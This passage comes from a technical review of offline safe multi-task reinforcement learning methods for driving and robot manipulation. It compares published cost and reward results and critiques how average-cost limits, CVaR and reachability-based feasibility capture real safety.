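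A constraint can be inferred exactly from several tasks only under demanding conditions. For a problem with 100 states and five actions, Kim and colleagues' result requires 500 different experts. Each must have given up some reward because of the constraint, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Driving has infinitely many possible states, so no finite set of experts would meet this condition. The paper also gives a more practical guarantee for one task. A policy trained under the inferred constraint can earn at least as much reward as the expert while exceeding the expert's true cost by at most the algorithm's average error per step times the number of steps. An average error of 0.005 over 1,000 steps allows an excess cost of up to 5.

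The method also depends on all the tasks sharing one constraint. If that constraint must permit both an expert driving fast on a motorway and one driving slowly outside a school, it cannot set a speed limit strict enough for the school unless it accounts for location. Kim and colleagues' algorithm also has to train new policies each time it changes the constraint, which normally means acting in a simulator. Adapting it to offline data alone would bring back the problem of estimating the outcomes of unrecorded actions.

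### When tasks interfere with one another

A policy that identifies the task correctly can still perform badly, because training on one task can undo what the network learned from another. When Xue and colleagues trained a separate CoPDT policy for each task, the average cost was 1.11 times the limit, compared with 1.45 times for one policy trained on all 26 tasks. With the shared policy, the average rose from 1.21 to 2.20 in the velocity tasks but fell from 1.04 to 0.97 in the navigation tasks.

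The velocity tasks come in pairs that differ only in their thresholds, so part of this increase may be due to the policy confusing the two tasks in a pair. Limited capacity probably also contributes, because using a smaller transformer raised the average cost across all 26 tasks to 1.84.

Guan and colleagues' CDCP addresses a different source of interference. Training adjusts the network in the direction that most reduces the total error, or *loss*, over all tasks. If one task's loss would produce an adjustment of size 10 and another's an adjustment of size 1, the first task largely determines the direction. CDCP multiplies each task's loss by a weight that it adjusts during training. For example, weights of 0.55 and 5.5 would make both adjustments 5.5, the average of their original sizes.

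CDCP also gives slightly more influence to tasks that are learning slowly. Its target size for task *m* is

$$\bar G\left(\frac{\Delta_m}{\bar\Delta}\right)^{\eta},$$

where *Ḡ* is the average size of the adjustments, Δ<sub>m</sub> measures how much of the task's loss remains, and Δ̄ is the average of Δ<sub>m</sub> over tasks. Suppose 80 per cent of the loss remains in one task and 20 per cent in another. With η = 0.12, the value in Guan and colleagues' settings, the first task's target is about 6 per cent above the average and the second's is about 10 per cent below it. The main effect is therefore to make the tasks equally influential.

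The published formula measures each adjustment with respect to the task weights. Taken literally, this would make the adjustment's size independent of the weight, so changing the weight could not bring that size closer to the target. Guan and colleagues probably meant to measure the adjustment in the shared network, as in GradNorm, the earlier method they based theirs on.

Without reweighting, CDCP learned faster at first but ended with a lower reward, and its cost fluctuated and slightly exceeded the limit. Reweighting helps when one task dominates another, but not when two tasks require opposite changes to the same part of the network. It also balances how well the model imitates each task's recordings, not how well the policy stays within each task's cost limit.

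### Constraints absent from training

The hardest test of task identification is a constraint the policy has never encountered. Xue and colleagues tested CoPDT *zero-shot*, giving it new speed thresholds without further training. Its cost was only 0.01 times the limit for a simulated two-legged runner, but it exceeded the limit for the other two robots. The researchers then trained policies on six thresholds per robot instead of two. The table gives the cost divided by the limit of 10.

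| Robot | New threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on six thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 2.52 | 2.18 | 1.56 |
| Four-legged | 2.40 | 3.28 | 2.34 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.56 | 9.96 | 0.04 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.35 | 21.68 | 4.57 |

More training tasks helped every time, but three of the four costs were still over the limit. The hopper probably improved so much at 0.56 because the larger set included thresholds of 0.52 and 0.62, while the original two, 0.37 and 0.74, left a wide gap. At 0.35, below all the training thresholds, even six examples were not enough.

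Xue and colleagues consider CoPDT unsuitable for zero-shot use, where it performed noticeably worse than policies trained on the new task's data. They recommend training it further on a few recordings. With ten expert recordings of each new task, a pretrained CoPDT policy did better than one trained from scratch for four of five robots. For the fifth, the pretrained policy already met the cost limit, and further training made it worse. Guan and colleagues tested CDCP on three unseen driving tasks with a few expert examples, but only the combinations of road and traffic were new, not the definitions of cost.

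### Poor prompts and wrong prompts

Xue and colleagues tested how much CoPDT depends on expert prompts by replacing them with three kinds of poorer recordings from the same task. The table shows the average cost over 26 tasks, divided by the cost limit, for CoPDT and two alternatives.

| Prompt | CoPDT | CoPDT with one encoding network | CDT with a short segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.45 | 1.60 | 4.38 |
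| High cost | 1.41 | 1.88 | 4.95 |
| Low reward | 1.63 | 2.73 | 4.83 |
| Random actions | 2.37 | 3.19 | 5.31 |

Using high-cost recordings as prompts did not harm CoPDT's performance, perhaps because unsafe steps reveal the constraint. The results with these prompts also support separate networks more strongly than the earlier comparison with expert prompts, because the gap between the first two columns grows when the prompt is poor.

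Random actions worsened the results much more, with nearly all of the effect in four tasks. In one task with a swimming robot, the cost rose from 0.84 times the limit to 10.14 times the limit. A robot that moves at random probably makes little progress and seldom reaches a speed at which the threshold matters, so its recording contains little information for the encoder.

All these prompts came from the right task. A prompt from the wrong task could be more dangerous, because it may clearly indicate the wrong constraint. For the hopper, a recording from the task with a speed threshold of 0.74 could lead the policy to run at 0.70 where the threshold is 0.37, so that every step would have a cost. CoPDT has some protection, since its policy also receives the remaining cost, which would fall rapidly and might make the policy slow down. This protection works only if the program that counts the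 costs uses the right threshold.

CDCP's cost request also shrinks as costs accumulate, but its text description can contradict the car's observations. If the text describes sparse traffic and the distance readings show a crowded junction, the policy has to act on one or the other, and Guan and colleagues did not test which it would follow.

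## What have experiments in driving and manipulation shown?

In the main driving experiment, Guan and colleagues trained CDCP on all nine MetaDrive tasks at once, with a cost limit of 25 in each, and compared it with five other methods. They trained every method three times from different random starting points, kept the best policy from each run, and tested it over ten episodes.

The researchers built the five comparison methods themselves because they knew of no existing method for the problem. MTCPQ, MTCOptiDICE and MTCDT are multi-task versions of CPQ, COptiDICE and CDT that receive the task number as part of the state. CMTDiff and CMTDD are versions of two diffusion methods, MTDiff and DD, that also receive a requested cost.

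### Nine driving tasks with a limit of 25

The table gives the average cost in each task, followed by each method's averages over all nine.

| Road and traffic | CDCP | CMTDiff | MTCOptiDICE | MTCDT | CMTDD | MTCPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, sparse | 25.21 | 45.52 | 57.44 | 36.97 | 24.08 | 0.33 |
| Easy, mean | 24.68 | 40.07 | 54.33 | 33.18 | 23.61 | 0.33 |
| Easy, dense | 24.39 | 37.20 | 47.19 | 30.82 | 22.33 | 0.33 |
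| Medium, sparse | 20.68 | 22.44 | 38.44 | 14.60 | 21.27 | 1.21 |
| Medium, mean | 19.65 | 22.20 | 37.42 | 15.31 | 20.71 | 1.21 |
| Medium, dense | 18.75 | 20.55 | 34.65 | 14.68 | 18.86 | 1.21 |
| Hard, sparse | 24.94 | 31.06 | 32.66 | 19.57 | 21.90 | 0.33 |
| Hard, mean | 24.78 | 29.68 | 33.76 | 18.14 | 20.93 | 0.33 |
| Hard, dense | 24.43 | 23.61 | 22.18 | 16.88 | 20.09 | 0.33 |
| Mean cost | 23.06 | 30.26 | 39.79 | 22.24 | 21.53 | 0.62 |
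| Mean reward | 270.45 | 246.57 | 178.34 | 108.33 | 63.52 | −2.62 |
| Tasks within limit | 8 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

MTCDT's costs on the easy roads were 36.97, 33.18 and 30.82. Its mean cost of 22.24 looks acceptable because its costs in the other six tasks were below 20.

CDCP had the highest mean reward and kept its average cost within the limit of 25 in eight of the nine tasks. On the easy road with sparse traffic, its cost was 25.21. This excess is too small to mean much, because the average is uncertain by about 0.9 if the reported standard deviation of 5.17 describes 30 test episodes. But in six of the nine tasks, CDCP's average cost is within one standard error of the limit, so another round of test drives could put several of them over it.

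Applied strictly, the multi-task objective would rank CMTDD above CDCP. The objective allows only policies that stay within the cost limit in every task. This excludes CDCP, which exceeds the limit by 0.21, and CMTDD has the higher reward of the two remaining methods. Few designers would choose CMTDD, however, because its cost is almost as high as CDCP's and its reward is less than a quarter as large.

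CDCP had the lowest cost per 100 points of reward, at 8.5, compared with 12.3 for CMTDiff, 20.5 for MTCDT, 22.3 for MTCOptiDICE and 33.9 for CMTDD. Its lower cost therefore did not come from making less progress along the road.

MTCPQ stayed within the limit by hardly driving. Its reward and cost on each type of road were identical in sparse, medium and dense traffic, which suggests that the car's episodes ended before any other vehicle mattered. The SAC+BC agents, which had hardly learned to drive, had similarly low rewards and costs. (Guan and colleagues give MTCPQ's mean reward as −2.62 in one table and −3.28 in another. The rewards for the nine tasks average −3.28, so that figure is probably the right one.)

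CMTDiff is CDCP's closest competitor. On the easy road with sparse traffic, it earned slightly more reward than CDCP (330 against 326) but had a higher cost (46 against 25). On the hard road with dense traffic, its cost was lower than CDCP's by less than one unit, but it earned less reward (170 against 244).

CDCP's reward is also high compared with that of agents that ignore cost. Chemingui and colleagues trained nine reward-only IQL agents, one for each task, which had an average return of about 252 and an average cost of about 39. Adding a cost limit can never raise the highest possible return. If the two teams' returns are comparable, the IQL agents were therefore well short of that maximum, and part of CDCP's advantage comes from learning to drive better.

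CDCP's advantage may be overstated, because the same team designed it and adapted the competing methods, which might have done better with more tuning. MTCDT's reward varied especially widely, with a standard deviation of 113 around a mean of 176 on the easiest road.

Keeping the best version from each run also makes the results look better. Guan and colleagues do not say whether "best" refers to reward, cost or both, but comparing the versions requires driving them in the simulator, which a designer with only recorded data could not do. That designer would have to stop training at an arbitrary point and might get a worse policy. Since every method benefited from the same selection, the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the costs themselves.

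The comparison also leaves out nine separate CDCP policies, one for each task, so it can't show whether learning the tasks together made the driving better or worse than learning them separately.

### Other limits and denser traffic

Guan and colleagues then changed the limit without retraining CDCP. The table gives the average reward and cost over the nine tasks.

| Method | Limit 30: reward | Cost | Limit 20: reward | Cost | Limit 0: reward | Cost |
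|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDCP | 285.75 | 29.34 | 254.14 | 19.93 | 163.78 | 1.28 |
| CMTDiff | 278.36 | 33.85 | 223.16 | 26.39 | 168.93 | 13.38 |
| MTCOptiDICE | 188.27 | 41.95 | 162.81 | 33.17 | 125.16 | 21.94 |
| MTCDT | 119.50 | 28.32 | 103.62 | 18.48 | 84.39 | 8.63 |
| CMTDD | 87.94 | 26.97 | 50.12 | 17.35 | 28.76 | 0.85 |
| MTCPQ | −3.42 | 0.98 | −3.72 | 1.28 | −2.45 | 0.87 |

CMTDiff and MTCOptiDICE exceeded every cost limit on average. Every method exceeded the limit when it was zero. In that test, CDCP still earned 61 per cent of the reward it had earned with a limit of 25. CMTDiff earned about 3 per cent more than CDCP but incurred ten times the cost.

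As the cost limit tightened, CDCP lost more reward for each unit of cost it avoided. The loss was about 3.4 per unit between limits of 30 and 20, and about 4.8 per unit between 20 and zero.

These averages don't show the costs of individual tasks. At a limit of 25, CDCP's costs ranged from 18.75 to 25.21 across the tasks. Its mean of 19.93 is within a limit of 20, but a similar spread around that mean would put several tasks over the limit.

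To test CDCP on unfamiliar tasks, Guan and colleagues trained it on the six tasks with sparse or medium traffic, then gave it a few expert examples from each of the three tasks with dense traffic. On the medium road with dense traffic, CDCP earned a reward of 229.84 at a cost of 22.41, while CMTDiff earned 192.71 at a cost of 25.46. CDCP had earned 237.75 at a cost of 18.75 when its training included that task, so leaving it out reduced the reward by about 3 per cent and raised the cost by about a fifth.

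CDCP also stayed within its cost limit on the hard road. Guan and colleagues describe its cost on the easy road as nearly at the threshold, which probably means slightly above it. The policy had already trained on all three types of road, so only the heavier traffic was new.

### Twenty-six simulated robot tasks

Xue and colleagues tested CoPDT on more varied tasks than these, 16 in navigation and 10 in velocity, but none involves road traffic. In the hardest setting, one policy had to handle all 26 tasks under cost limits of 10, 20, 40 and 80. Each result is an average over the four limits, three training runs and 20 test episodes.

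The two baselines are Prompt-CDT, a version of CDT that is given a short segment of an expert's recording, and MTCDT, a version without one. This MTCDT also lacks the task number that Guan and colleagues gave theirs. The table groups the published results by type of task, with cost again divided by the limit.

| Method | Navigation: within limit | Reward | Cost | Velocity: within limit | Reward | Cost |
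|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPDT | 12 of 16 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 4 of 10 | 0.65 | 2.20 |
| Prompt-CDT | 2 of 16 | 0.42 | 3.04 | 5 of 10 | 0.85 | 6.53 |
| MTCDT | 2 of 16 | 0.40 | 2.75 | 3 of 10 | 0.85 | 6.54 |

CoPDT stayed within the cost limit in 16 tasks, Prompt-CDT in seven and MTCDT in five. CoPDT's lead comes entirely from the navigation tasks. In the velocity tasks, it met the limit in one fewer task than Prompt-CDT, but its cost never exceeded five times the limit, while Prompt-CDT's reached 35 times the limit in one task.

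CoPDT's lower cost came with a lower reward. Its average reward over all 26 tasks was 0.38, against 0.58 for Prompt-CDT, and in navigation its reward was only half of Prompt-CDT's. In five of the 16 tasks where CoPDT stayed within its cost limit, its normalised reward was below 0.1. Four of those are the Button tasks, in which the robot has to press the right button, so a reward near zero means that it seldom did. CoPDT's average cost over all the tasks was still 1.45 times the limit.

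Averaging over limits may also make the count of 16 look better than it is. Suppose a policy's cost is 1.5 times the strictest limit, equal to the next, 0.8 times the third and 0.5 times the loosest. The average is 0.95, so the task counts as within its limit even though the policy exceeded the strictest limit by 50%. Xue and colleagues also tested the methods on all 26 tasks with a single limit. CoPDT stayed within the limit in 11 tasks, Prompt-CDT in six and MTCDT in four. Their abstract claims that CoPDT satisfies its constraints in more than twice as many tasks. This is true with four limits, but with one limit it is not true against Prompt-CDT.

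When a separate policy was trained for each task, CoPDT and FISOR each stayed within the cost limit in 16 of the 26 tasks, LSPC in 14, and CPQ and CDT in seven each. The shared CoPDT policy also stayed within the limit in 16 tasks, but its average cost was higher than that of the separate CoPDT policies.

### A robot arm with an obstacle in the way

Four of these tasks, in which a simple robot pushes a box, are the closest to manipulation. CoPDT stayed within the cost limit in all four, with rewards between 0.06 and 0.18. Experiments with robot arms and hands come from other studies.

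In *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated arm from recordings alone. The arm had to reach a point, or pick up, push or slide an object to a target, with an obstacle in a random position. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the target and incurred a cost for coming too close to the obstacle. The cost limit was 1.5 per episode.

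RbSL trains two policies. One is trained to reach the target, and a *recovery policy* takes over when a cost critic predicts too much danger. The recovery policy learns only from recordings of successful attempts that incurred some cost, because an attempt that never came near the obstacle contains no example of getting away from it.

The published rule for switching between the policies has a flaw. The cost critic follows the formula

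$$Q_c(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big],$$

where *c* is 0 or 1. Once a violation occurs, the factor 1 − *c* becomes zero and later violations no longer count, so the estimate can never exceed 1. The recovery policy is supposed to take over when the estimate exceeds the limit, which is 1.5. Taken literally, it would never act. The program presumably uses a lower threshold or adds up all future costs, as another line of the paper does.

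Cao and colleagues mixed recordings of a trained expert with recordings of random movements. The table gives RbSL's average cost for three of the four tasks.

| Share of expert data | Pick and place | Push | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 2.14 | 2.11 | 1.21 |
| 10% | 2.52 | 2.43 | 1.75 |

RbSL stayed within its cost limit every time when at least half of the data came from the expert, but exceeded it in five of the six cases shown when the expert's share was 20 per cent or less. Its success rate also fell, from 56 to 24 per cent in the sliding task, as the expert's share dropped from 100 to 10 per cent.

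RbSL succeeded in 73 per cent of episodes, at an average cost of 1.216, across 14 combinations of task and data, including two for the reaching task. The four other methods had average success rates between 42 and 65 per cent and average costs between 2.0 and 6.4. RbSL did better on both measures partly because hitting the obstacle tended to stop the arm from completing the task. Avoiding collisions and succeeding mostly go together in these tasks, which makes them an easier test than tasks where the riskier route earns more reward.

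Whether RbSL is a multi-task method depends on what counts as a task. One policy handles many target positions, and each position could count as a task because it gives a different reward. But the cost limit applies to the average over all the positions, as a pooled limit would. Cao and colleagues also do not describe one policy that can reach, pick, push and slide.

### Two hands and a ball

Yu and colleagues study robotic hands with many joints. In two of their four main tasks, a pair of simulated hands moves a ball to a target position. In the other two, one hand throws an object and the other catches it. The cost measures how far index-finger joints move outside their permitted range. The cost limit is 30 per 75-step episode, or an average of 0.4 per step.

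Their method, RBGA, starts with recordings but does not stop there. It trains a policy called the *guide* on a million recorded steps for each task, then trains a second policy, the learner, by letting it act in a simulator. At each step, both policies propose an action, and a cost critic estimates how much more cost each would lead to. RBGA compares these estimates with the part of the limit that the episode has not yet used:

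1. It takes the guide's action if its estimated cost fits within the remaining limit and is at most 1 higher than the estimate for the learner's action.
2. Otherwise it takes the learner's action, if that fits within the remaining limit.
3. If neither fits, it takes the action with the lower estimated cost.

Suppose an episode has already incurred a cost of 22, which leaves 8 before it reaches the limit. If the estimated costs are 7 for the guide's action and 6.5 for the learner's, RBGA follows the guide. If they are 7 and 5, it follows the learner, because the guide's action would add too much cost compared with the learner's. If they are 12 and 10, both exceed the remaining 8, and it again follows the learner.

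The guide takes part in fewer and fewer steps and drops out after 40,000 of the 100,000 training updates, which also ends the comparison with the remaining limit. The learner acts alone for the rest of training, as does the finished policy. RBGA's budget rule therefore offers protection only early in training, not when the hand is in use.

Yu and colleagues compared RBGA with six other training methods, running each three times. They report that RBGA achieved higher rewards and success rates in all four tasks and kept cost close to the limit, though not necessarily within it. They present the results as curves, without exact figures. When they switched off the budget rule, the policy took longer to reach the cost limit and earned no more reward, so the rule mainly helped by lowering cost sooner.

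Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experiments suggest. They prove an upper bound on how much mixing in the guide's actions can raise the expected excess over the cost limit. With the settings they used, this bound starts at 37.5, above the limit of 30 itself, even if the cost critic makes no errors. It shrinks to zero as the guide is phased out.

Yu and colleagues also tested RBGA on a wheeled robot with an arm and a gripper, which had to close a drawer or move an object to a higher platform. RBGA again had the highest success rate at moving the object. In that task, the robot incurs a cost for entering a restricted area near the furniture, but not for what the gripper does to the object.

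### Which experiments combine all three conditions?

The problem has three parts: learning only from recordings, using one policy for several tasks, and keeping within a cost limit. CDCP and CoPDT address all three, but neither controls a robotic arm or hand. The two manipulation methods each leave out at least one of the three parts.

| Study | Learns from recordings alone | One policy for several tasks | Cost limit |
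|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, CDCP | Yes | Nine driving tasks | Yes |
| Xue and colleagues, CoPDT | Yes | 26 navigation and velocity tasks | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues, RbSL | Yes | Many target positions within one kind of task | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues, RBGA | No | None described | Yes |

RBGA is far from offline, since its settings imply about 41 million simulated steps, or more than half a million attempts at the task, after the million recorded steps. That many attempts would put a great deal of wear on a real hand, and many of the early ones would be unsafe.

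Vision-language-action models are natural candidates for meeting all three conditions, because one network already follows many written instructions. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA already train such models with safety costs. However, ShieldVLA's results are averages over five benchmarks, which can hide a high cost on one of them, as MTCDT's average does for the easy roads. Such a model also counts as offline only if it never acts, even in a simulator, while learning to stay within its cost limits.

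### Real traffic records and real robots

CDCP and CoPDT learned from simulated data and ran only in simulation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Online Distillation*, instead built simulated driving tasks from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. In their method, GOLD, a large decision transformer first learns to imitate expert drivers. It then guides a much smaller network that learns by driving in the simulated scenes.

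The reasons for the second stage were that records of real traffic seldom contain collisions and that large transformers can be too slow to control a car. Speed is also a concern for CDCP, which makes 600 predictions for every action.

Li, Liu and colleagues report that GOLD did better than both its offline guide and methods that learned safe driving from scratch. But GOLD is not an offline method, because its small network learns by acting. It also handles safety by adding a weighted cost to the reward, so it has the weaknesses of a penalty and does not enforce a limit directly. The result supports using real records as a starting point but gives no evidence that they are enough to teach a policy to meet a cost limit.

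Both manipulation teams tried their policies on real robots. Cao and colleagues trained RbSL in a simulation of their equipment, where it succeeded in 96.7 per cent of attempts at an average cost of 0.978. WGCSL, a method that ignores cost, succeeded in 78.3 per cent at a cost of 1.493. Both costs were within the limit of 1.5. They then ran the RbSL policy on a real Panda arm without further training. A camera located the objects by colour, and the arm pushed a green object around a red obstacle to its target.

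Yu and colleagues used a real robotic arm with a many-jointed hand to grasp a cube. A depth camera and a separate program estimated the cube's position and orientation. They transferred the policy directly from the simulator to the robot.

Neither team gives the number of real attempts, the success rate or the cost on the real robot. The demonstrations show that the policies worked outside the simulator at least once, which is useful to know because small differences in friction or camera position could have made them fail completely. They provide little evidence of how often the robots would collide. Even ten successes in a row would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate of one in four.

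## Does keeping the average cost under a limit make a car or robot safe?

More trials on a real robot would give a better estimate of its average cost, but a robot with a low average can still have rare disasters. Suppose one car has a cost of 0.3 in each of 100 drives, and another has no cost in 99 drives and a cost of 30 in the last. Both average 0.3 per drive, so any limit on average cost that allows one also allows the other, even though 0.3 could mean slight speeding and 30 could mean a long slide into oncoming traffic.

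### Limits on the worst outcomes

A designer can limit the average over the worst episodes only. This average is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. At a level of 5 per cent, it is the mean cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes. The first car's CVaR is 0.3. The second car's is 6, because its five worst drives have costs of 30, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The general formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\big]\Big\},$$

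where α is the fraction of episodes and ν is a cut-off between the worst outcomes and the rest. For the second car, the best cut-off is 0, which gives 0.3/0.05 = 6.

A *state-wise constraint* is even stricter, because it must hold at every step of every episode. The choice of constraint matters for the car behind the lorry, which has a limit of 0.3 and a cost of 1 for overtaking.

| Requirement | Car overtakes | Expected return |
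|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0.3 | 30% of the time | 5.80 |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 0.3 | 1.5% of the time | 4.09 |
| No cost at any step | Never | 4.00 |

Limiting the cost of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes removes nearly all the benefit of overtaking, because an outcome with a probability of 5 per cent or more fills that entire group.

Rare outcomes are also hard to measure. Guan and colleagues tested CDCP on 30 drives for each task. If one drive in 100 ended in disaster, 30 drives would have a 74 per cent chance of including no disasters. Rare disasters are also hard to learn from. At the same rate, a thousand recorded drives would contain about ten disasters, which is little data for learning how they begin.

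### What a limit of 25 allows

DSRL's creators don't say what each event costs, but if every unsafe step adds 1, a drive at CDCP's limit of 25 could contain any of the following:

- 25 separate contacts that last one step each
- one scrape along a barrier that lasts 25 steps, or two and a half seconds at MetaDrive's default of ten steps per second
- 25 steps of speeding and no contact with anything
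- 24 steps of speeding and then a crash that ends the drive

The last case is the most troubling because a crash that ends the episode can add its cost only once. A car could crash on every trip and still be within a limit of 25, as long as it incurred at most 24 units of cost before each crash. The published averages don't show whether CDCP drives like this.

A yes-or-no cost also ignores how bad each event is. A car that hits something at 50 km/h has 25 times the kinetic energy it would have at 10 km/h, but either collision adds 1 to the cost. The cost also doesn't distinguish hitting a traffic cone from hitting a cyclist, or harming a passenger who chose to ride in the car from harming a pedestrian who made no such choice.

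A graded cost could reflect severity. In *POCE*, Guan, Shen and colleagues changed the costs in standard simulated tasks from either 0 or 1 to any value between 0 and 1. A graded cost can separate a light touch from a violent one, but ten light touches at 0.1 each still add up to the same total as one violent impact at 1. The designer also has to choose the scale, and so still faces the difficulty of deciding how much cost to assign to a crash.

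### Mistakes in the cost itself

A cost kept separate from the reward can still contain the kind of mistake that Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards, most of which valued a crash above staying parked. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains an example but does not remark on it. The paper compared seven methods on the nine MetaDrive tasks with a strict cost limit of 5. CPQ had the lowest average cost, about 1.2 per drive, but its normalised reward was negative in every task. Its car probably leaves the road almost at once, like the SAC+BC agents that had hardly learned to drive. Judged by average cost, a car that fails on every trip is marginally safer than the next-best method, which makes real progress and has an average cost of 1.25.

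The total cost counts unsafe steps over a drive whose length depends on how the car drives, so a car that crashes early can stay under the limit. Measuring cost per kilometre, or separately counting the drives that end in a crash, would reveal this problem.

Harms missing from the cost function matter as much as errors in calculating the cost. MetaDrive's standard cost function doesn't check for hitting a human, so a policy trained on it could have a cost of zero and still run someone over. The agent has no incentive to exploit such gaps unless doing so increases its reward, so the danger arises in situations such as when cutting across a pavement saves time.

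When the cost is separate from the reward, an engineer can read its list of events and notice that pedestrians are missing. The same omission is harder to see in a reward that mixes progress, comfort and penalties. Someone still has to check the list, though, and enforcing a wrong cost more strictly does not correct it.

### Learning where violations are still avoidable

Zheng and colleagues call limits on average cost unacceptable for safety-critical industrial use. Their method, FISOR, aims for no violations at all. It replaces the sum of costs with a maximum. A function *h*(*s*) is positive if state *s* breaks the constraint, and zero or negative otherwise. FISOR then estimates

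$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\;\max_{t}\;h(s_t),$$

which is the worst violation that will follow from *s* under the policy that keeps it smallest. If this value is zero or less, some policy can avoid every violation from here on, and the state is *feasible*. If it is positive, a violation is unavoidable. A car that is too close to a stationary lorry to stop or swerve is already in an infeasible state. The idea comes from *reachability analysis*, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can still avoid.

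Setting an ordinary cost limit to zero doesn't achieve the same thing in practice. Future cost is never negative, so a safe state would need an estimate of exactly zero, and a neural network's estimates are nearly always slightly off. FISOR's *h* is negative in safe states, which leaves room for small errors on both sides of the boundary. When Zheng and colleagues used an ordinary cost estimate to find the feasible states instead, the average normalised reward on eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks fell from 0.39 to −0.03, and the cost exceeded the limit on two of them.

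FISOR learns the value from recorded steps with the update

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\}.$$

FISOR fits *V*<sub>h</sub> close to the lowest *Q*<sub>h</sub> among the recorded actions, so it never has to estimate the value of an unrecorded one. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with weights that depend on whether the state is feasible. In a feasible state, high-reward actions get more weight, and any action with a positive *Q*<sub>h</sub> gets none. In an infeasible state, the weights ignore reward and favour the actions that make the violation smallest. At run time, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated danger.

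The instructions for infeasible states are essential because a policy that learns only how to act while safe has not learned what to do after its first mistake. Without them, the cost in CarGoal2, a navigation task among hazards, rose from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit.

FISOR was the only one of the seven methods within its limit in all 26 tasks, which had limits of 5 or 10. Its aim, though, was zero. Its average cost rounded to zero in seven tasks, none of them in MetaDrive. CDCP, when asked for zero cost, had an average cost of 1.28 in the nine driving tasks, so FISOR's 1.25 is hardly different, even though it pursues zero violations by design. (FISOR trained a separate policy for each task, and CDCP used one for all nine.)

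Part of the gap comes from the way the critic learns. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which builds on FISOR, follows Zheng and colleagues in setting *h* to −1 for a step without cost and 25 for a step with one. Suppose an action leads to a violation with probability *p* and is otherwise harmless. Training by squared error pulls the estimate towards the average outcome, which, if we ignore discounting, is

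$$25p-(1-p)=26p-1 .$$

This is negative whenever *p* is below 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent. An action that ends in a violation 3 per cent of the time therefore counts as feasible, even if the critic has learned perfectly from unlimited data. The choice of 25 turns a requirement of zero violations into a limit on their probability. A value of 999 would lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, but rare violations would then produce enormous training errors and probably make the estimates less stable.

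Discounting weakens the estimate further. If a violation is certain but *k* steps away, the value is 26γ<sup>k</sup> − 1. At γ = 0.99, this becomes negative when the violation is more than 324 steps away. This hardly matters for a car that can still brake, but more so when an early decision, such as entering a one-way tunnel with too little fuel, makes a distant failure certain.

### Acting more cautiously near danger

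*Latent Feasibility Guidance* presents FOCAL, which keeps FISOR's division into feasible and infeasible states but generates each action in a single pass. A network turns a random code into an action, and the spread of the code depends on the estimated danger:

$$\sigma(s)=\text{the value of } -V_h(s),\ \text{kept between } \sigma_{\min} \text{ and } 1 .$$

When no danger is predicted, *V*<sub>h</sub> is −1 and the codes have their full spread. At a value of −0.3, the spread falls to 0.3, provided the minimum spread is no higher than that. The policy then chooses among less varied actions, closer to those the network rates as most typical. By the averaging above, −0.3 corresponds to a 2.7 per cent chance of a violation. FOCAL also trains two danger critics and uses the more pessimistic estimate, which partly offsets the underestimation that affects cost critics.

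This makes sense if typical behaviour near danger is safe. But the caution depends on the critic detecting the danger. If the critic wrongly gives an unfamiliar junction a value of −1, FOCAL samples without restriction where it should be careful. The paper also bounds how dangerous the actions used as training targets can be, but the bound applies to the learned critic's estimate of danger, so it can't detect an error in that critic.

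The paper reports that FOCAL stayed within the specified cost limits in every DSRL task tested. This also measures average cost, so a method can pass the test and still commit the occasional violation that feasibility analysis is meant to prevent.

### Tracking what remains of the limit

Requiring zero violations is too strict for some tasks, so *Beyond Hard Constraints* adapts reachability to a limit above zero. Its method, BCRL, compares the agent's remaining allowance with the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after an action. This prevents the agent from using up its allowance in a state where every course of action has a high cost.

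Simply subtracting each cost from the allowance works if the world is predictable but can fail if it isn't. Suppose a car has an allowance of 3 and turns into a street at no immediate cost. Half the time the street is clear and the car can finish without further cost. The other half, it is blocked, and even the best driving will add 4. The lowest expected cost is 2, so the turn is allowed. But if the street is blocked, the car will exceed its allowance of 3 whatever it does, so no permissible action remains.

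BCRL's version for unpredictable worlds updates the allowance δ differently:

$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

*Q*<sub>C</sub>* is the lowest expected future cost after the action, and *V*<sub>C</sub>* is the lowest expected future cost from the state the action leads to. Without discounting, the car in the example has 3 − 2 = 1 to spare. Its new allowance is 0 + 1 = 1 if the street is clear and 4 + 1 = 5 if it is blocked. The new allowances still average 3, and the car always has a permissible action.

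The drawback is that bad luck raises a car's allowance. The car on the blocked street may now incur more cost than the original limit of 3, because the car on the clear street incurs less. This rule is sensible for a company that cares about total losses, but it doesn't protect the people on the blocked street.

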